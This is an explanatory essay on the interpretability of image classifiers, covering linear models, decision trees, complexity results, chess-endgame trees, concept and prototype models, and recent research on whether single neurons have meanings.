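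The true limit is often lower, because a black pixel can't get any darker. Suppose all the weights have a size of 0.1, and 600 pixels are black, half of them with negative weights. An attacker can't raise the score by darkening those 300 pixels, so the limit falls from 7.84 to 4.84.

Doubling all the weights and the constant doubles both the limit and the score, so the smallest change that alters the label stays the same. The endless growth of weights on separable data therefore does no harm in itself, but the direction of the weights does matter. Gradient descent favours a direction that keeps training images far from the boundary in straight-line distance. A method that changes one weight at a time, as Soudry and colleagues mention, favours the direction with the largest margin relative to the sum of absolute weights. With weights in that direction, the training images withstand the largest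 e, so the choice of training method affects which small changes the classifier resists best.

A computer can solve the same problem for a tree. For each leaf with a different label, it finds the largest change that any pixel on the path would need, and then it picks the leaf where this change is smallest. This takes almost no time for 900 leaves. The answer can be a single brightness level, because darkening a pixel from 128 to 127 changes the result of a test for "brighter than 127", and MNIST has unusually many pixels at 128.

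These limits don't cover moving a digit by one pixel, which changes many brightness values by a lot. But there are only 24 ways to move a digit by up to two pixels in each direction, so a computer can run the model on all of them.

### Which questions are hard

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared trees, linear classifiers and neural networks by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about them. They assumed black-and-white inputs and two classes. Their main questions were how few inputs must be flipped to change the answer, what the smallest sufficient reason for the answer is, and, when some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a "yes".

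A linear classifier with five pixels illustrates the questions. Its weights are 4, 3, −2, 1 and 1, its constant is −3, and it outputs "yes" if the score is at least zero. On an image where pixels 1, 2 and 4 are white (1) and the others are black (0), the score is 4 + 3 + 1 − 3 = 5. Flipping only pixel 1, 2, 3 or 4 would lower the score by 4, 3, 2 or 1 respectively, and flipping only pixel 5 would raise it by 1.

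To find the smallest change, the computer flips the pixels with the largest effects first. Flipping pixel 1 leaves a score of 1, and flipping pixel 2 as well gives −2, so the answer changes after two flips. To find the smallest sufficient reason, the computer fixes pixels in the same order. If only pixel 1 is fixed, the worst values for the others lower the score by 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, to −1, so pixel 1 isn't sufficient. If pixel 2 is fixed too, the score can't fall below 2, so pixels 1 and 2 are a sufficient reason.

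Counting the combinations that give a "yes" has no such shortcut. With pixel 1 fixed, there are 16 ways to fill in the other four, and 15 of them give a "yes". Trying every combination is feasible with five pixels but not with 784.

In the table, "easy" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
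|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy | Harder (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Easy | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| Count the fillings | Easy | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

Problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ are probably hard even for a machine that could solve any NP-complete problem instantly. The class coNP contains questions for which a "no" is easy to check, here by producing a filling that changes the classifier's output. Counting problems in #P are generally thought to be harder still.

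Trees and linear classifiers are both easier to analyze than neural networks overall, but neither is easier overall than the other. Counting fillings is easy for a tree because each leaf accounts for a known number of them, and the computer just adds these numbers up. Finding the smallest reason is hard for a tree because there can be a huge number of candidate sets and no ranking of pixels to guide the search.

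These labels describe the worst case, which may never come up. Arenas and colleagues needed less than three seconds on average to find the smallest sufficient reason in their MNIST trees. Barceló and colleagues also showed that counting for a linear classifier becomes manageable if the weights have few digits. If 784 weights average 0.1 in size and have two decimals, their sums can take at most 7,841 different values. A computer can count the fillings that reach each value by going through the pixels one by one, which takes about 6 million additions.

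Barceló and colleagues call one type of model more interpretable "in terms of complexity" than another if questions about it are easier to answer, but they don't claim this is the right definition of interpretability. They note that most definitions depend on people, that their ranking depends on the questions they chose, and that each of their questions concerns a single input. The scrambled digits support their caution, because rearranging the pixels doesn't change how hard any of these questions is for a computer, but it ruins the picture of the weights for a person.

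### Questions about every image at once

A pixel can have a nonzero weight in a linear classifier and still never affect the label. Suppose a classifier has three black-or-white pixels with weights 10, 10 and 1 and a constant of −10. If pixels 1 and 2 are both black, the score is −10 or −9. Otherwise it is at least 0. Pixel 3 changes the score by only 1, which is never enough to change the label.

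Checking whether a pixel with a small weight ever matters means checking whether some combination of the other weights lands close enough to the threshold. This is a version of subset-sum, a classic hard problem. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) uses it to prove that checking whether a set of inputs determines the label of every image is coNP-complete for linear classifiers, although the same check for one image is easy. Both checks are easy for trees. The check for every image is also coNP-complete for neural networks, so by this measure a linear classifier is no easier than a network with hidden units.

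Bassan and colleagues also proved that every model that can give more than one label has exactly one minimal set of inputs that determines all its labels. But a single decision can have billions of minimal reasons, as Audemard and colleagues found for an MNIST tree. For a tree, a computer can quickly find the minimal set for all images by comparing pairs of leaves. This set may be large, since it includes every pixel that affects the label of even one possible image.

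These advantages disappear quickly when models vote. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that checking a sufficient reason and finding the smallest change are already hard for two linear classifiers that decide together. Making the models tiny doesn't help if there can be many of them.

In an ensemble of decision trees, the number of trees matters more than their size. If that number is fixed, a computer can answer most of the questions in polynomial time by checking every combination of one leaf from each tree. Three trees of 900 leaves give 729 million combinations, which is feasible to check. With 100 such trees, the number of combinations has 296 digits. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when developers want to compute explanations, though a person who had to read the trees might well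 prefer the shallow ones.

### Exact answers about a neural network

A computer can sometimes answer such questions about a model that wasn't designed to be readable. Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, points out that numerical classifiers often implement a logical function. If all the inputs and outputs are yes or no, this function captures the model's behaviour exactly.

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. A unit has three on/off inputs, A, B and C, with weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05, and a constant of −0.52. It outputs 1 if the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. If C is off, the unit outputs 1 when A or B is on, and if C is on, it outputs 1 only when both A and B are on. This rule requires no arithmetic and gives the same output as the weights for all eight possible inputs.

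They did this for a whole network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. It was a small convolutional network with two layers of local filters, and it classified 98.74 percent of the test images correctly. A program translated each unit into logic and combined the results into a single circuit with 5,900 nodes. The circuit is too large for a person to take in, but its structure allows a computer to answer many questions quickly.

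The network mentioned earlier always answers 0 when three particular pixels of the 256 are white. These three pixels are the smallest sufficient reason for one correctly classified 0. The network therefore labels at least an eighth of all possible images as 0, including many that look like 1s. Shi and colleagues made one such image by keeping the three pixels white and filling in the rest to resemble a 1. They concluded that the network hadn't learned the conceptual difference between the two digits, only which pixels separated them well in the training images.

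The exact answer came from the logical circuit, and the network didn't have to be simple enough for a person to follow.

Exact analysis can also reveal differences between models with similar test accuracy. Shi and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, from different random starting weights, to tell ones from twos. The first network's test accuracy was 98.18 percent and the second's was 96.93 percent. Over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, the minimum number of pixel flips needed to change the answer averaged 11.77 for the first network and 3.62 for the second. Nearly all of those images look like static, so the averages for real test images matter more. Those were closer, at 4.47 and 2.61, and for some test images a single flip changed the second network's answer.

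The method can reach its limits sooner on a linear classifier than on a network. Each unit in the first layer of the convolutional network looks at only nine pixels, which keeps its logical form small. When the researchers trained a single unit on all 256 pixels, which is a linear classifier, the size of the logical form grew exponentially with the number of digits in the weights. The translation worked with two digits of precision, which still left the classifier right 98.6 percent of the time, but with five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. A computer can still find the smallest change to a single image quickly, because it only has to sort the weights.

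## A correct decision tree that chess experts could not understand

A model can be proven correct on every possible input and still be too hard for people to understand. Chess researchers found this around 1980 with decision trees for endgames, in which only a few pieces are left on the board. A computer can work out the right answer for every legal position in a small endgame, and the trees matched all of those answers, but chess experts couldn't understand the trees.

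The trees came from ID3, a program by J. R. Quinlan that grows trees from examples much as CART does. It builds a tree from a small sample of positions, adds to the sample some positions that the tree gets wrong, and builds a new tree, repeating this until no errors are left. In *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, Gaines quotes Quinlan's 1991 account of how experts reacted to one such tree. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, had reported that the experts didn't find even "a few glimmers of sense" in it, "just a total blackout".

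Michie used "concept expression" for a correct description that a computer can run and a person can absorb and use. Quinlan agreed that a tree a person can't absorb and use isn't knowledge. The passage doesn't identify the endgame or the experts, or explain what they tried to do with the tree, so it reports an opinion rather than an experiment.

### Meaningful questions in an unreadable tree

According to Gaines, the features in Quinlan's studies came from interviews with chess experts about what mattered in a position. One rook-against-knight problem had 647 cases and seven features, including the distance between the black king and the knight, and whether the king, rook and knight stood in line. If the trees had instead tested raw positions, such as whether a knight stands on f6, they would have been the chess equivalent of pixel trees, and the experts' confusion would be easy to explain.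 *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) also notes that the early ID3 work used carefully selected features, and that experts struggled because the trees were so complex.

Chess players could understand each question in the tree but not the tree as a whole. This suggests that replacing the pixels in a pixel tree with named features may not be enough to make it understandable.

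### Nine small trees

In the Edinburgh thesis *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, Shapiro (1983) looked for a way to make such trees readable. One practical reason was that productivity at the Hoogovens steel mill had fallen abruptly in 1975, after it installed an automated control system. A study found that the operators didn't fully understand the control programs, so they stood back and intervened too late.

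In Shapiro's remedy, structured induction, an expert splits the problem into named subproblems. If a subproblem is still too complicated to program directly, the expert splits it again. ID3 then builds a small tree for each subproblem from the expert's examples, starting with the lowest-level subproblems. Each finished tree becomes a single question in the tree above it. Shapiro allowed at most seven features per tree and aimed to keep the program for each basic feature short enough to fit on one screen.

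The main test was an endgame in which White has a king and a pawn on a7, Black has a king and a rook, and White moves next. The pawn needs one more step, to a8, to become a queen. White can force a win in 129,825 of the 209,718 legal positions. Shapiro knew of no written rules for telling these positions from the rest.

The top-level tree is short enough to put into words. White wins if it can safely capture the rook. Otherwise, White fails to win if Black can delay the new queen, if Black controls a8, if White is in stalemate, or if Black threatens a delayed skewer. (In a skewer, the rook checks the king and captures the piece behind it when the king moves away.) In all other positions, White wins. Two of these conditions have trees of their own, and the delay is split further:

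| Level | Question | Tests in its tree | Positions that reach it | Answer "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the position won for White? | 5 | 209,718 | 129,825 |
| 2 | Can Black delay the new queen? | 5 | 188,327 | 43,663 |
| 2 | Is there a delayed skewer? | 6 | 108,535 | 101 |
| 3 | Delay because Black threatens mate? | 5 | 188,327 | 821 |
| 3 | Delay because White's king is on a8? | 4 | 187,506 | 3,152 |
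| 3 | Delay because White's king is in check? | 7 | 184,354 | 32,698 |
| 3 | Delay because of a double attack? | 6 | 151,656 | 6,962 |
| 4 | Can Black exploit the double attack? | 6 | 6,584 | 6,094 |
| 4 | Can Black soon attack a8? | 5 | 30,714 | 27,677 |

The program can also print the reasons for an answer. In one example, White's king is on g8, Black's king is on c7 and the rook is on d4. If the pawn becomes a queen on a8, the rook goes to d8 and attacks both the king and the queen. If White's king moves away, the rook takes the queen, and if the queen takes the rook, Black's king takes the queen. The program prints that Black's king controls the square the rook needs, so there is a double attack, which causes a delay, so White doesn't win. A chess player can check each step on a board.

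### The same questions without the structure

Shapiro also gave ID3 all the basic features at once, without the subproblems, and produced 50 ordinary trees.

| | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Positions classified correctly | 100% | 100% |
| Nodes | 108, in nine trees | 95.6 on average, 82 in the smallest |
| Examples needed | 61 | 175 |
| Cost per position (kilobyte-seconds) | 0.135 | 0.114 |

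The unstructured trees were smaller and tested the same basic features, and their memory use multiplied by running time was about 15 percent lower. So if the structured version was easier to understand, fewer nodes or better features can't be the reason. The structure reduced how much a reader has to keep in mind at once.

One test in the smallest unstructured tree is whether a skewer threat is lurking. In the structured version, this test appears only when White's king is in check, because it concerns what happens after the king escapes. In the unstructured tree, it also appears as the thirteenth test on a path where the third test has already established that the king isn't in check. A chess player understands the test but can't tell why it appears there.

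The structure also contains knowledge about the endgame. When Shapiro gave ID3 the 61 examples from the structured version but not the subproblems, the resulting trees classified only 72 percent of positions correctly on average. Always answering "won" would be correct for 62 percent of positions.

### Did anyone understand the structured version?

Shapiro wanted a rule that was "brain-compatible", meaning that a person could understand it and check it mentally against any position. Shapiro rated the unstructured trees as poor by this standard and the structured trees for this endgame as excellent. But these ratings are Shapiro's own judgement, and nobody compared how well chess players could use the two versions.

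The thesis does contain some indirect evidence. Danny Kopec, a US National Master who had supplied many of the examples, compared three printed explanations of the position described above and preferred the shortest. A complete list of correct answers later showed that the trees still had 15 errors. Shapiro used the printed explanations to correct them all in under two hours, whereas similarly subtle errors had earlier taken about twenty times as long. Robert Reinke and Daniel Fraisl, who hadn't built the original trees, reused the subproblems for an endgame with the pawn on b7. In about two weeks they built new trees that classified 94.8 percent of positions correctly, although the old subproblems didn't fit the new endgame as neatly. Their work is probably the best evidence, because people have to understand a set of subproblems fairly well to adapt it.

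The experts had included a test for checkmate, but ID3 left it out because other tests already gave the right answer. In one position where White is checkmated, the trees' result is correct: White doesn't win. But the explanation, which no chess player would accept, is a delay caused by the king being on a8. Shapiro regarded this as a fault and proposed letting experts insist on certain tests.

Shapiro also translated the trees into an English manual, but made mistakes in the translation. In the tree for the last question in the table, Black can soon attack a8 if its king isn't in the rook's way and any one of four further conditions holds. The manual requires all four, so Black's king would have to be on the a-file and the eighth rank at the same time. A chess player who reads this will suspect an error, but a list of pixel tests would look just as plausible with "and" in place of "or".

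Rob Gordon and Marcel Schoppers, who built the first version with Shapiro, wrote in their project report that they knew of no evidence that people couldn't understand more general trees. Gaines was also less impressed with Shapiro's result and found even the small trees fairly difficult to understand. Gaines gave the same data to a program that writes rules with exceptions, such as "White wins unless Black controls a8". The program produced a description that Gaines considered about as simple as the structured one, without using any subproblems from experts.

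So an expert-designed hierarchy may not be the only solution. But Gaines didn't test any readers either, and thought chess experts still needed to examine the rarer exceptions. Gaines also points out that the features still contained the experts' knowledge. The chess work therefore supports the limited conclusion that good features weren't enough to make an ordinary tree understandable, and that the description needed some further organisation.

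### The human window

Michie used the term "human window" for the range of descriptions that people can use. *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, relates it to the trade-off between time and space in playing chess endgames. A player who remembers more answers has less to calculate. People can use a description only if it requires neither too much memory nor too much calculation.

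The endgame with a king and a pawn against a lone king could be solved either by memory alone or by a lot of calculation from a few rules. A lookup table with the answer for each of the 83,622 positions in which Black moves next requires no calculation, but nobody could memorise it. The rules of chess are easy to memorise and in principle determine every answer, but applying them takes too much calculation. There are about seven possible moves each turn, and a win can take 38 moves, counting both sides. A simple search would therefore have to consider about 7³⁸ positions, a number with 33 digits.

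Image classifiers can be compared in the same way, using the MNIST models from earlier sections:

| Description | To remember | To calculate for one image |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table for black-and-white images | 2⁷⁸⁴ answers | Nothing |
| CART tree | About 1,800 nodes | At most about 19 comparisons |
| Linear classifier, all weights | 7,840 weights and 10 constants | 15,689 steps |

A person would have to memorize too much to simulate the lookup table or the tree, and the linear classifier would also take too much calculation. The picture of its weights for 0, a blue ring, is easy to remember, but nobody can work out a score from that memory.

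A linear classifier with five pixels per digit comes much closer to fitting the human window. But it is only a stricter form of simulatability that limits memory as well as calculation, so a reader might learn nothing about digits even from a model that fits the window.

Nobody knows exactly where the limits are. Shapiro concluded that people can handle trees of up to about seven tests if each test either settles the answer or leads to the next one. But Shapiro had adopted seven as a rule of thumb before building the trees, so the experiments couldn't show that eight would have been too many. Even a small set of rules can be hard to understand. Shapiro describes the rules of a 1977 program for the endgame with a king and a pawn against a king as completely opaque, though there were only 48 of them and the program was always correct.

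Sometimes a small loss of accuracy makes a description shorter. One of Shapiro's trees for that endgame decides whether the pawn can reach the last rank without help from its king. Dropping two features for special cases reduced the tree from 17 nodes to 13, and the smaller tree still classified about 99.998 percent of positions correctly. Shapiro suggested that people might do better with such a rule and a separate way of handling the exceptions.

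Ai and colleagues later tested a version of the window on people. They set one limit on the complexity of the rules and another on how much a person has to keep track of while applying them. Participants played a disguised form of noughts and crosses, and some received explanations based on rules that a program had learned. The rules used the idea of a pair, which is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. For example, a player can force a win with a move that creates two pairs while the opponent has none. A player who has learned what a pair is doesn't need to work through all the opponent's replies. Explanations within both limits helped people play better than those who learned alone, while explanations outside them made people play worse. This is much better evidence than the opinions about chess trees, though it comes from very simple games.

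### Where chess differs from vision

Chess experts already had words for the intermediate concepts that made Shapiro's hierarchy possible, such as skewers, forks and stalemate. Someone who wants to rebuild a pixel tree in the same way has to find suitable concepts first.

People have words such as "loop" and "bar" for the parts of handwritten digits, but these are harder to turn into tests than Shapiro's chess features. The programs written by hand for his features were short, about fifteen statements on average, because a chess position specifies exactly where each piece is. An image contains only brightness values, so a program that looks for a loop has to find it at any position and size, and decide whether a small gap in the stroke matters.

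Small chess endgames also have a complete list of correct answers, so Shapiro could find the last 15 errors among more than 200,000 positions. No such list exists for images, so a tree that tests for loops and bars could be wrong about kinds of handwriting that nobody had thought to include.

A name can also stop matching what its test does. In the endgame with a king and a pawn against a king, the researchers often changed the program for a feature to correct a single error. Shapiro called the results "cumbersome and internally opaque" and rated these trees as less understandable than those for the harder endgame, even though they had the same kind of hierarchy. A test called "has a loop" could also stop matching its name if a developer kept adjusting it until the classifier got a few more 9s right.

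## Replacing pixels with larger parts

The trees and linear classifiers in the earlier examples are hard to interpret mainly because their inputs are single brightness values. An alternative is to turn the pixels into a smaller number of features that mean something to people, and then apply a small readable model to those features. If h is the step from the image x to the features and g is the readable model, the classifier is

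f(x) = g(h(x))

In a pixel model, h leaves the pixels unchanged. In Shapiro's chess work, h was a set of short programs, and in the small tree that used named digit features, it measured features such as a digit's width. Nobody knows how to write a short program that finds a wing or a whisker in any photograph, so for photographs h is nearly always a neural network.

### Regions chosen for each image

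A program can shrink the input by choosing which pixels of each image the classifier receives and blacking out the rest. In *From Pixels to Perception*, Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025) argue that choosing single pixels defeats the purpose. They hid 80 percent of an image with three masks. One kept evenly spaced pixels, another dimmed pixels instead of removing them, and the third kept a few connected regions. Predictive performance was about the same with each mask, but only the region mask gives a reader any idea which part of the picture mattered.

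Evenly spaced pixels form a smaller copy of the whole picture, so a classifier can do well with them. Dimming every pixel to a fifth of its brightness removes even less information, though a person would see almost nothing in the dimmed picture. In the four-pixel image from the first section, pixel 2 would drop from 231 to 46.2, but raising its dog weight from 1.3 to 6.5 would give the same product as before, 300.3.

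The paper's own method, P2P, first divides the image into superpixels, which are small connected regions of similar colour. A fixed program does this without training. A neural network called the selector then computes a value for every pixel and averages the values within each region to get the probability of keeping that region. The selector also learns which regions tend to belong together. P2P then randomly samples whether to keep each region, sets the rejected ones to black, and passes the result to a second neural network, which outputs the label.

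Training rewards correct labels and penalises masks that keep too much of the image. If p is the expected share of pixels kept, the penalty is −log(1 − p) when p is above a chosen limit and zero otherwise. With a limit of 20 percent, the penalty is 2.30 for keeping 90 percent of the image, 0.69 for keeping half, and zero for keeping 19 percent. The penalty is based on pixels because penalising the number of regions would favour large regions.

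A classifier needs more evidence for some images than for others, so Vandenhirtz and Vogt trained P2P with random limits between 5 and 100 percent. For a new image, P2P raises the limit in steps until the classifier is as certain as the user requires. They report that P2P predicts about as well as networks that receive the whole image.

P2P gives the reader a label and a mostly black picture, but no readable model, because both networks stay hidden. Rudin criticises heat maps for a similar gap, with an example in which the maps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same for one photograph. P2P improves on a heat map because its classifier never receives the blacked-out pixels. But someone who sees that P2P kept the dog's head still doesn't know what about the head led to the label.

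### Resemblance to stored examples

Rudin's own proposal for images is a model by Chaofan Chen and colleagues that compares parts of an image with parts of training images. A convolutional network turns the image into a coarse grid, often 7 by 7, with a list of numbers at each position. The model also stores prototypes, which are lists of the same kind taken from patches of training images. For each prototype, it finds the grid position with the closest list and converts the distance into a similarity score. A linear classifier then adds up the scores.

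For example, a photograph of a bird might have a similarity of 4 to a stored patch of a sparrow's head, 3 to one of a sparrow's wing and 1 to one of a finch's beak. If each of these prototypes has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for the other, the sparrow scores 4 + 3 − 0.5 = 6.5 and the finch scores 1 − 2 − 1.5 = −2.5. The reader can compare each prototype with the matching patch of the photograph and check the sum.

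This supplies some of what a region mask leaves out, because the reader learns that a part counted because it resembled a particular part of a known sparrow. But the network measures similarity between lists of numbers, and the reader can't see what made two lists close. It could be the stripes on the head, the overall colour or the twig behind the bird. Each grid position also usually depends on a much larger part of the photograph than the patch the model displays.

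### Named concepts

Koh and colleagues proposed the concept bottleneck model in 2020. People name its features before training, by labeling the training images with concepts as well as classes. In one application, the images were knee X-rays and the concepts were signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs. A neural network learns to predict the concepts from the image, and a small model computes the answer from the concepts alone. The reader sees the predicted concepts, their weights and the answer, but not how the network arrived at the concepts.

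The named step also lets a person correct the model. A simple model for telling 4s from 9s could have a weight of 4 for "closed loop", a weight of −3 for "open top", and a constant of −1. A positive score means 9. If the network misses the loop in a faint 9 and outputs 0 for both concepts, the score is −1 and the label is 4. Someone who notices the loop can change its value to 1, which raises the score to 3 and corrects the label. A pixel model can't be corrected this way, because a person who can see that the digit is a 9 doesn't know which brightness value to change, and usually none of them is wrong.

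The drawback is that somebody has to choose the concepts and label thousands of images with them. If the list leaves out an important concept, accuracy drops, as it did with the five named digit features.

### A sparse last layer

An ordinary network for photographs already ends in a linear classifier. ResNet-50, for example, turns a photograph into the values of 2,048 hidden units and has 2,048 weights for each of 1,000 classes. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), Wong, Santurkar and Madry fitted a new last layer without changing the rest of the trained network. They combined the L1 penalty with a penalty on squared weights, which makes the choice between two similar features less arbitrary than the L1 penalty alone. About 20 features per class were enough to keep most of the accuracy.

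With 20 features, a clerk needs 40 steps to compute one class's score. At five seconds per step, computing and comparing all 1,000 scores would take 57 hours, but computing and comparing just two takes 81 steps, or less than seven minutes. People often care about just two classes, for instance when a network mistakes one breed of dog for another.

Unlike concepts, these features have no names, so a reader has to guess what each one responds to from pictures that activate it strongly. In a human study, participants used such pictures to guess which label the network would choose, and they did better with the sparse layer than with the original one. How much this proves depends on how researchers score the guesses.

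### Ten named features against a thousand pixels

The advantage of named features looks very different once the network that produces them is included. Take a yes/no decision about an image of 1,000 pixels. A linear pixel model needs 1,000 weights and a constant. A linear model on ten named features needs ten weights and a constant, plus something to compute the features. A very small network could do this with one layer of 100 hidden units:

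| | 1,000 pixels | 10 named features |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the readable part | 1,001 | 11 |
| Parameters in the feature-producing part | 0 | 101,110 |
| Steps in the readable part | 2,001 | 21 |
| Steps in the feature-producing part | 0 | 202,110 |
| Time by hand, readable part only | 2.8 hours | under 2 minutes |
| Time by hand, everything | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |

The readable part of the second model is about 90 times smaller than the pixel model, but it contains only one in 9,000 of the second model's parameters. The imbalance is far greater for photographs. ResNet-50 without its last layer has about 23.5 million parameters and needs roughly 4 billion multiplications and as many additions per image. A clerk would need nearly 1,300 years to do this arithmetic for one image.

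So the second model is simulatable only for someone who accepts the ten features as given. People often accept inputs this way. A doctor who uses a risk score based on blood pressure, for example, doesn't calculate the pressure from the cuff sensor's raw signal. The pixel model doesn't require anyone to accept features as given, but nobody can interpret the part of it that they can read.

The features also have to be correct. If each of the ten is correct for 95 percent of images and the errors are independent, all ten are correct for only about 60 percent. For the other 40 percent, the reader gets a correct calculation with at least one false input.

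### What the network underneath can hide

Critics of these designs object that only the step from features to class is readable. The step from pixels to features is still hard to understand, and a feature may not match its label. A network can also report a feature correctly for the wrong reason. In their bird data, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, so they labelled all crows as having black wings if more than half did. A network trained on such labels can recognise a crow by its beak and report black wings without using the wings at all, in which case the explanation "a crow, because it has black wings" would be backwards.

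A model can also use a feature to pass on information that the feature's name doesn't describe. Suppose the concept "closed loop" has a value between 0 and 1, and training the two parts together leads the network to output 0.90 for a typical image of the digit 0 and 0.80 for a typical 6. A reader would take both values as "yes". A last layer with a weight of 100 and a constant of −85 turns them into scores of 5 and −5, so the model can separate the two digits using a concept that is true of both. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that concept models leak information in this way.

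Region masks have a similar weakness. Vandenhirtz and Vogt mention an earlier argument that a selector can encode the answer in the mask. For instance, it could keep a region near the top of the picture for every cat and one near the bottom for every dog. The classifier could then tell cats from dogs by the region's position alone, even if the region showed only wallpaper, and the reader would wrongly conclude that the wallpaper was the evidence.

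Their tests would catch only some of this. One measures how much of the kept area lies on the object, so a mask full of wallpaper would score badly. But a selector could still pass by keeping the head for one class and the tail for another. Another test blacks out the highest-rated pixels step by step to see whether the prediction changes. The prediction would also change in a model that relies on the region's position, because blacking out the region also removes that clue.

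Prototypes can be confusing because the network's measure of similarity can differ from a person's. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues found in 2021 that even slight traces of JPEG compression could cause the network to match patches in ways that made no sense to people.

Most of these faults have partial remedies. A developer can round concept values to yes or no, which removes the difference between 0.90 and 0.80, or train the network on the concept labels alone, so that training doesn't reward it for encoding other information. Training a classifier with random masks prevents it from learning to associate a region's position with a class. Each remedy may reduce accuracy, because the leaked information improved the predictions.

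A better defence is that developers can test named features one by one without understanding the network. To find out whether "black wings" depends on the wings, a developer can cover the wings in some photographs, recolour them in others, and count the errors. Pixels can't be tested this way because a pixel's value represents nothing beyond its brightness. Even after these tests, a concept network can fail on kinds of photographs that the developer didn't think of trying.

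Rudin also disputes the assumption that a readable model has to be less accurate. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to larger improvements. That project used data with meaningful columns. For computer vision, where she concedes that deep learning has a large advantage, Rudin claims only that some forms of interpretability don't reduce accuracy. The claim is plausible for prototypes, but most of that accuracy comes from the underlying network, which is as hard to read as before.

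### Do single neurons have meanings?

The objection assumes that people can't interpret the inside of a large network. If each hidden unit had its own meaning, researchers could also interpret the part of the network that produces the features.

Some hidden units in image networks clearly respond to parts larger than a pixel. *Curve Detectors* (2020) describes such units, also called neurons, in InceptionV1, an early network for classifying photographs. Each responds most strongly to curves of a particular orientation and gradually less as the orientation changes, whatever the curve's brightness, texture or colour. Nobody designed them to detect curves, and the training only rewarded correct labels. The same neuron is applied at every position in the image, so when a curve moves, the response moves with it. A single pixel's brightness doesn't indicate a curve's orientation, and it can change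 when the curve's colour or position does.

Other neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, responded to unrelated things. The most famous one, in InceptionV1, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited it in arguing that the neuron isn't a natural unit for human understanding, and *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* (2023) called hard-to-interpret mixed neurons ubiquitous. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same neuron when they rarely interfere. Many researchers therefore stopped reading neurons directly and instead trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the first network's activity as a longer list of features.

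In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, had worked on the early InceptionV1 research, which found almost no interpretable neurons in the network's last layer. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same but retrained it with later design improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

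Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for specific cars. This bears on superposition, because if a shortage of neurons forced unrelated concepts together, the small versions should have had many neurons that mixed such concepts.

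The cat-and-car neuron may also have a simple explanation. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks it responded to a V shape that cat faces and cars share. If so, the neuron looked mixed only because people described it with the wrong words. But people can find something in common between almost any two things. A fairer test would be to show the neuron Vs that belong to neither cats nor cars, and cats and cars without the V, rather than rely on the pictures that first suggested the idea.

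The vision result is striking, and anyone can check it by browsing the retrained network. But Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis, and "easily interpretable" is a person's judgement. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* identifies this subjectivity as one of the two main problems with studying single neurons. Someone may know that the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly all show wheels and still be unable to predict its response to a new picture.

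Other researchers had broader doubts. The same news summary reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the post little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. Those doubts are mostly about how far the findings extend to today's largest models. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is still unclear.

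### Tests on language models

Most of the recent measurements come from language models, whose neurons respond to pieces of text. They show how researchers can test more strictly whether a neuron has a meaning, but not that neurons in image classifiers have meanings.

Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, and that about another 7 percent have two related jobs. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity, so a neuron with a different job on each side counts as two poles with one job each. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak responses are included.

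Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, examined both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in a Llama model was active for a question about a password-cracking program and for another about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushed the model towards the word "John", which is part of the program's name, John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Researchers could examine an image classifier's neurons in the same way, by checking which classes each one supports.

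Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether short descriptions of neurons were good enough to make predictions. The researchers gave descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model to a second language model, which could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text rarely resembles the description. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with values simulated from the description, which repaired 73 percent of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. They also found some neurons that really were polysemantic.

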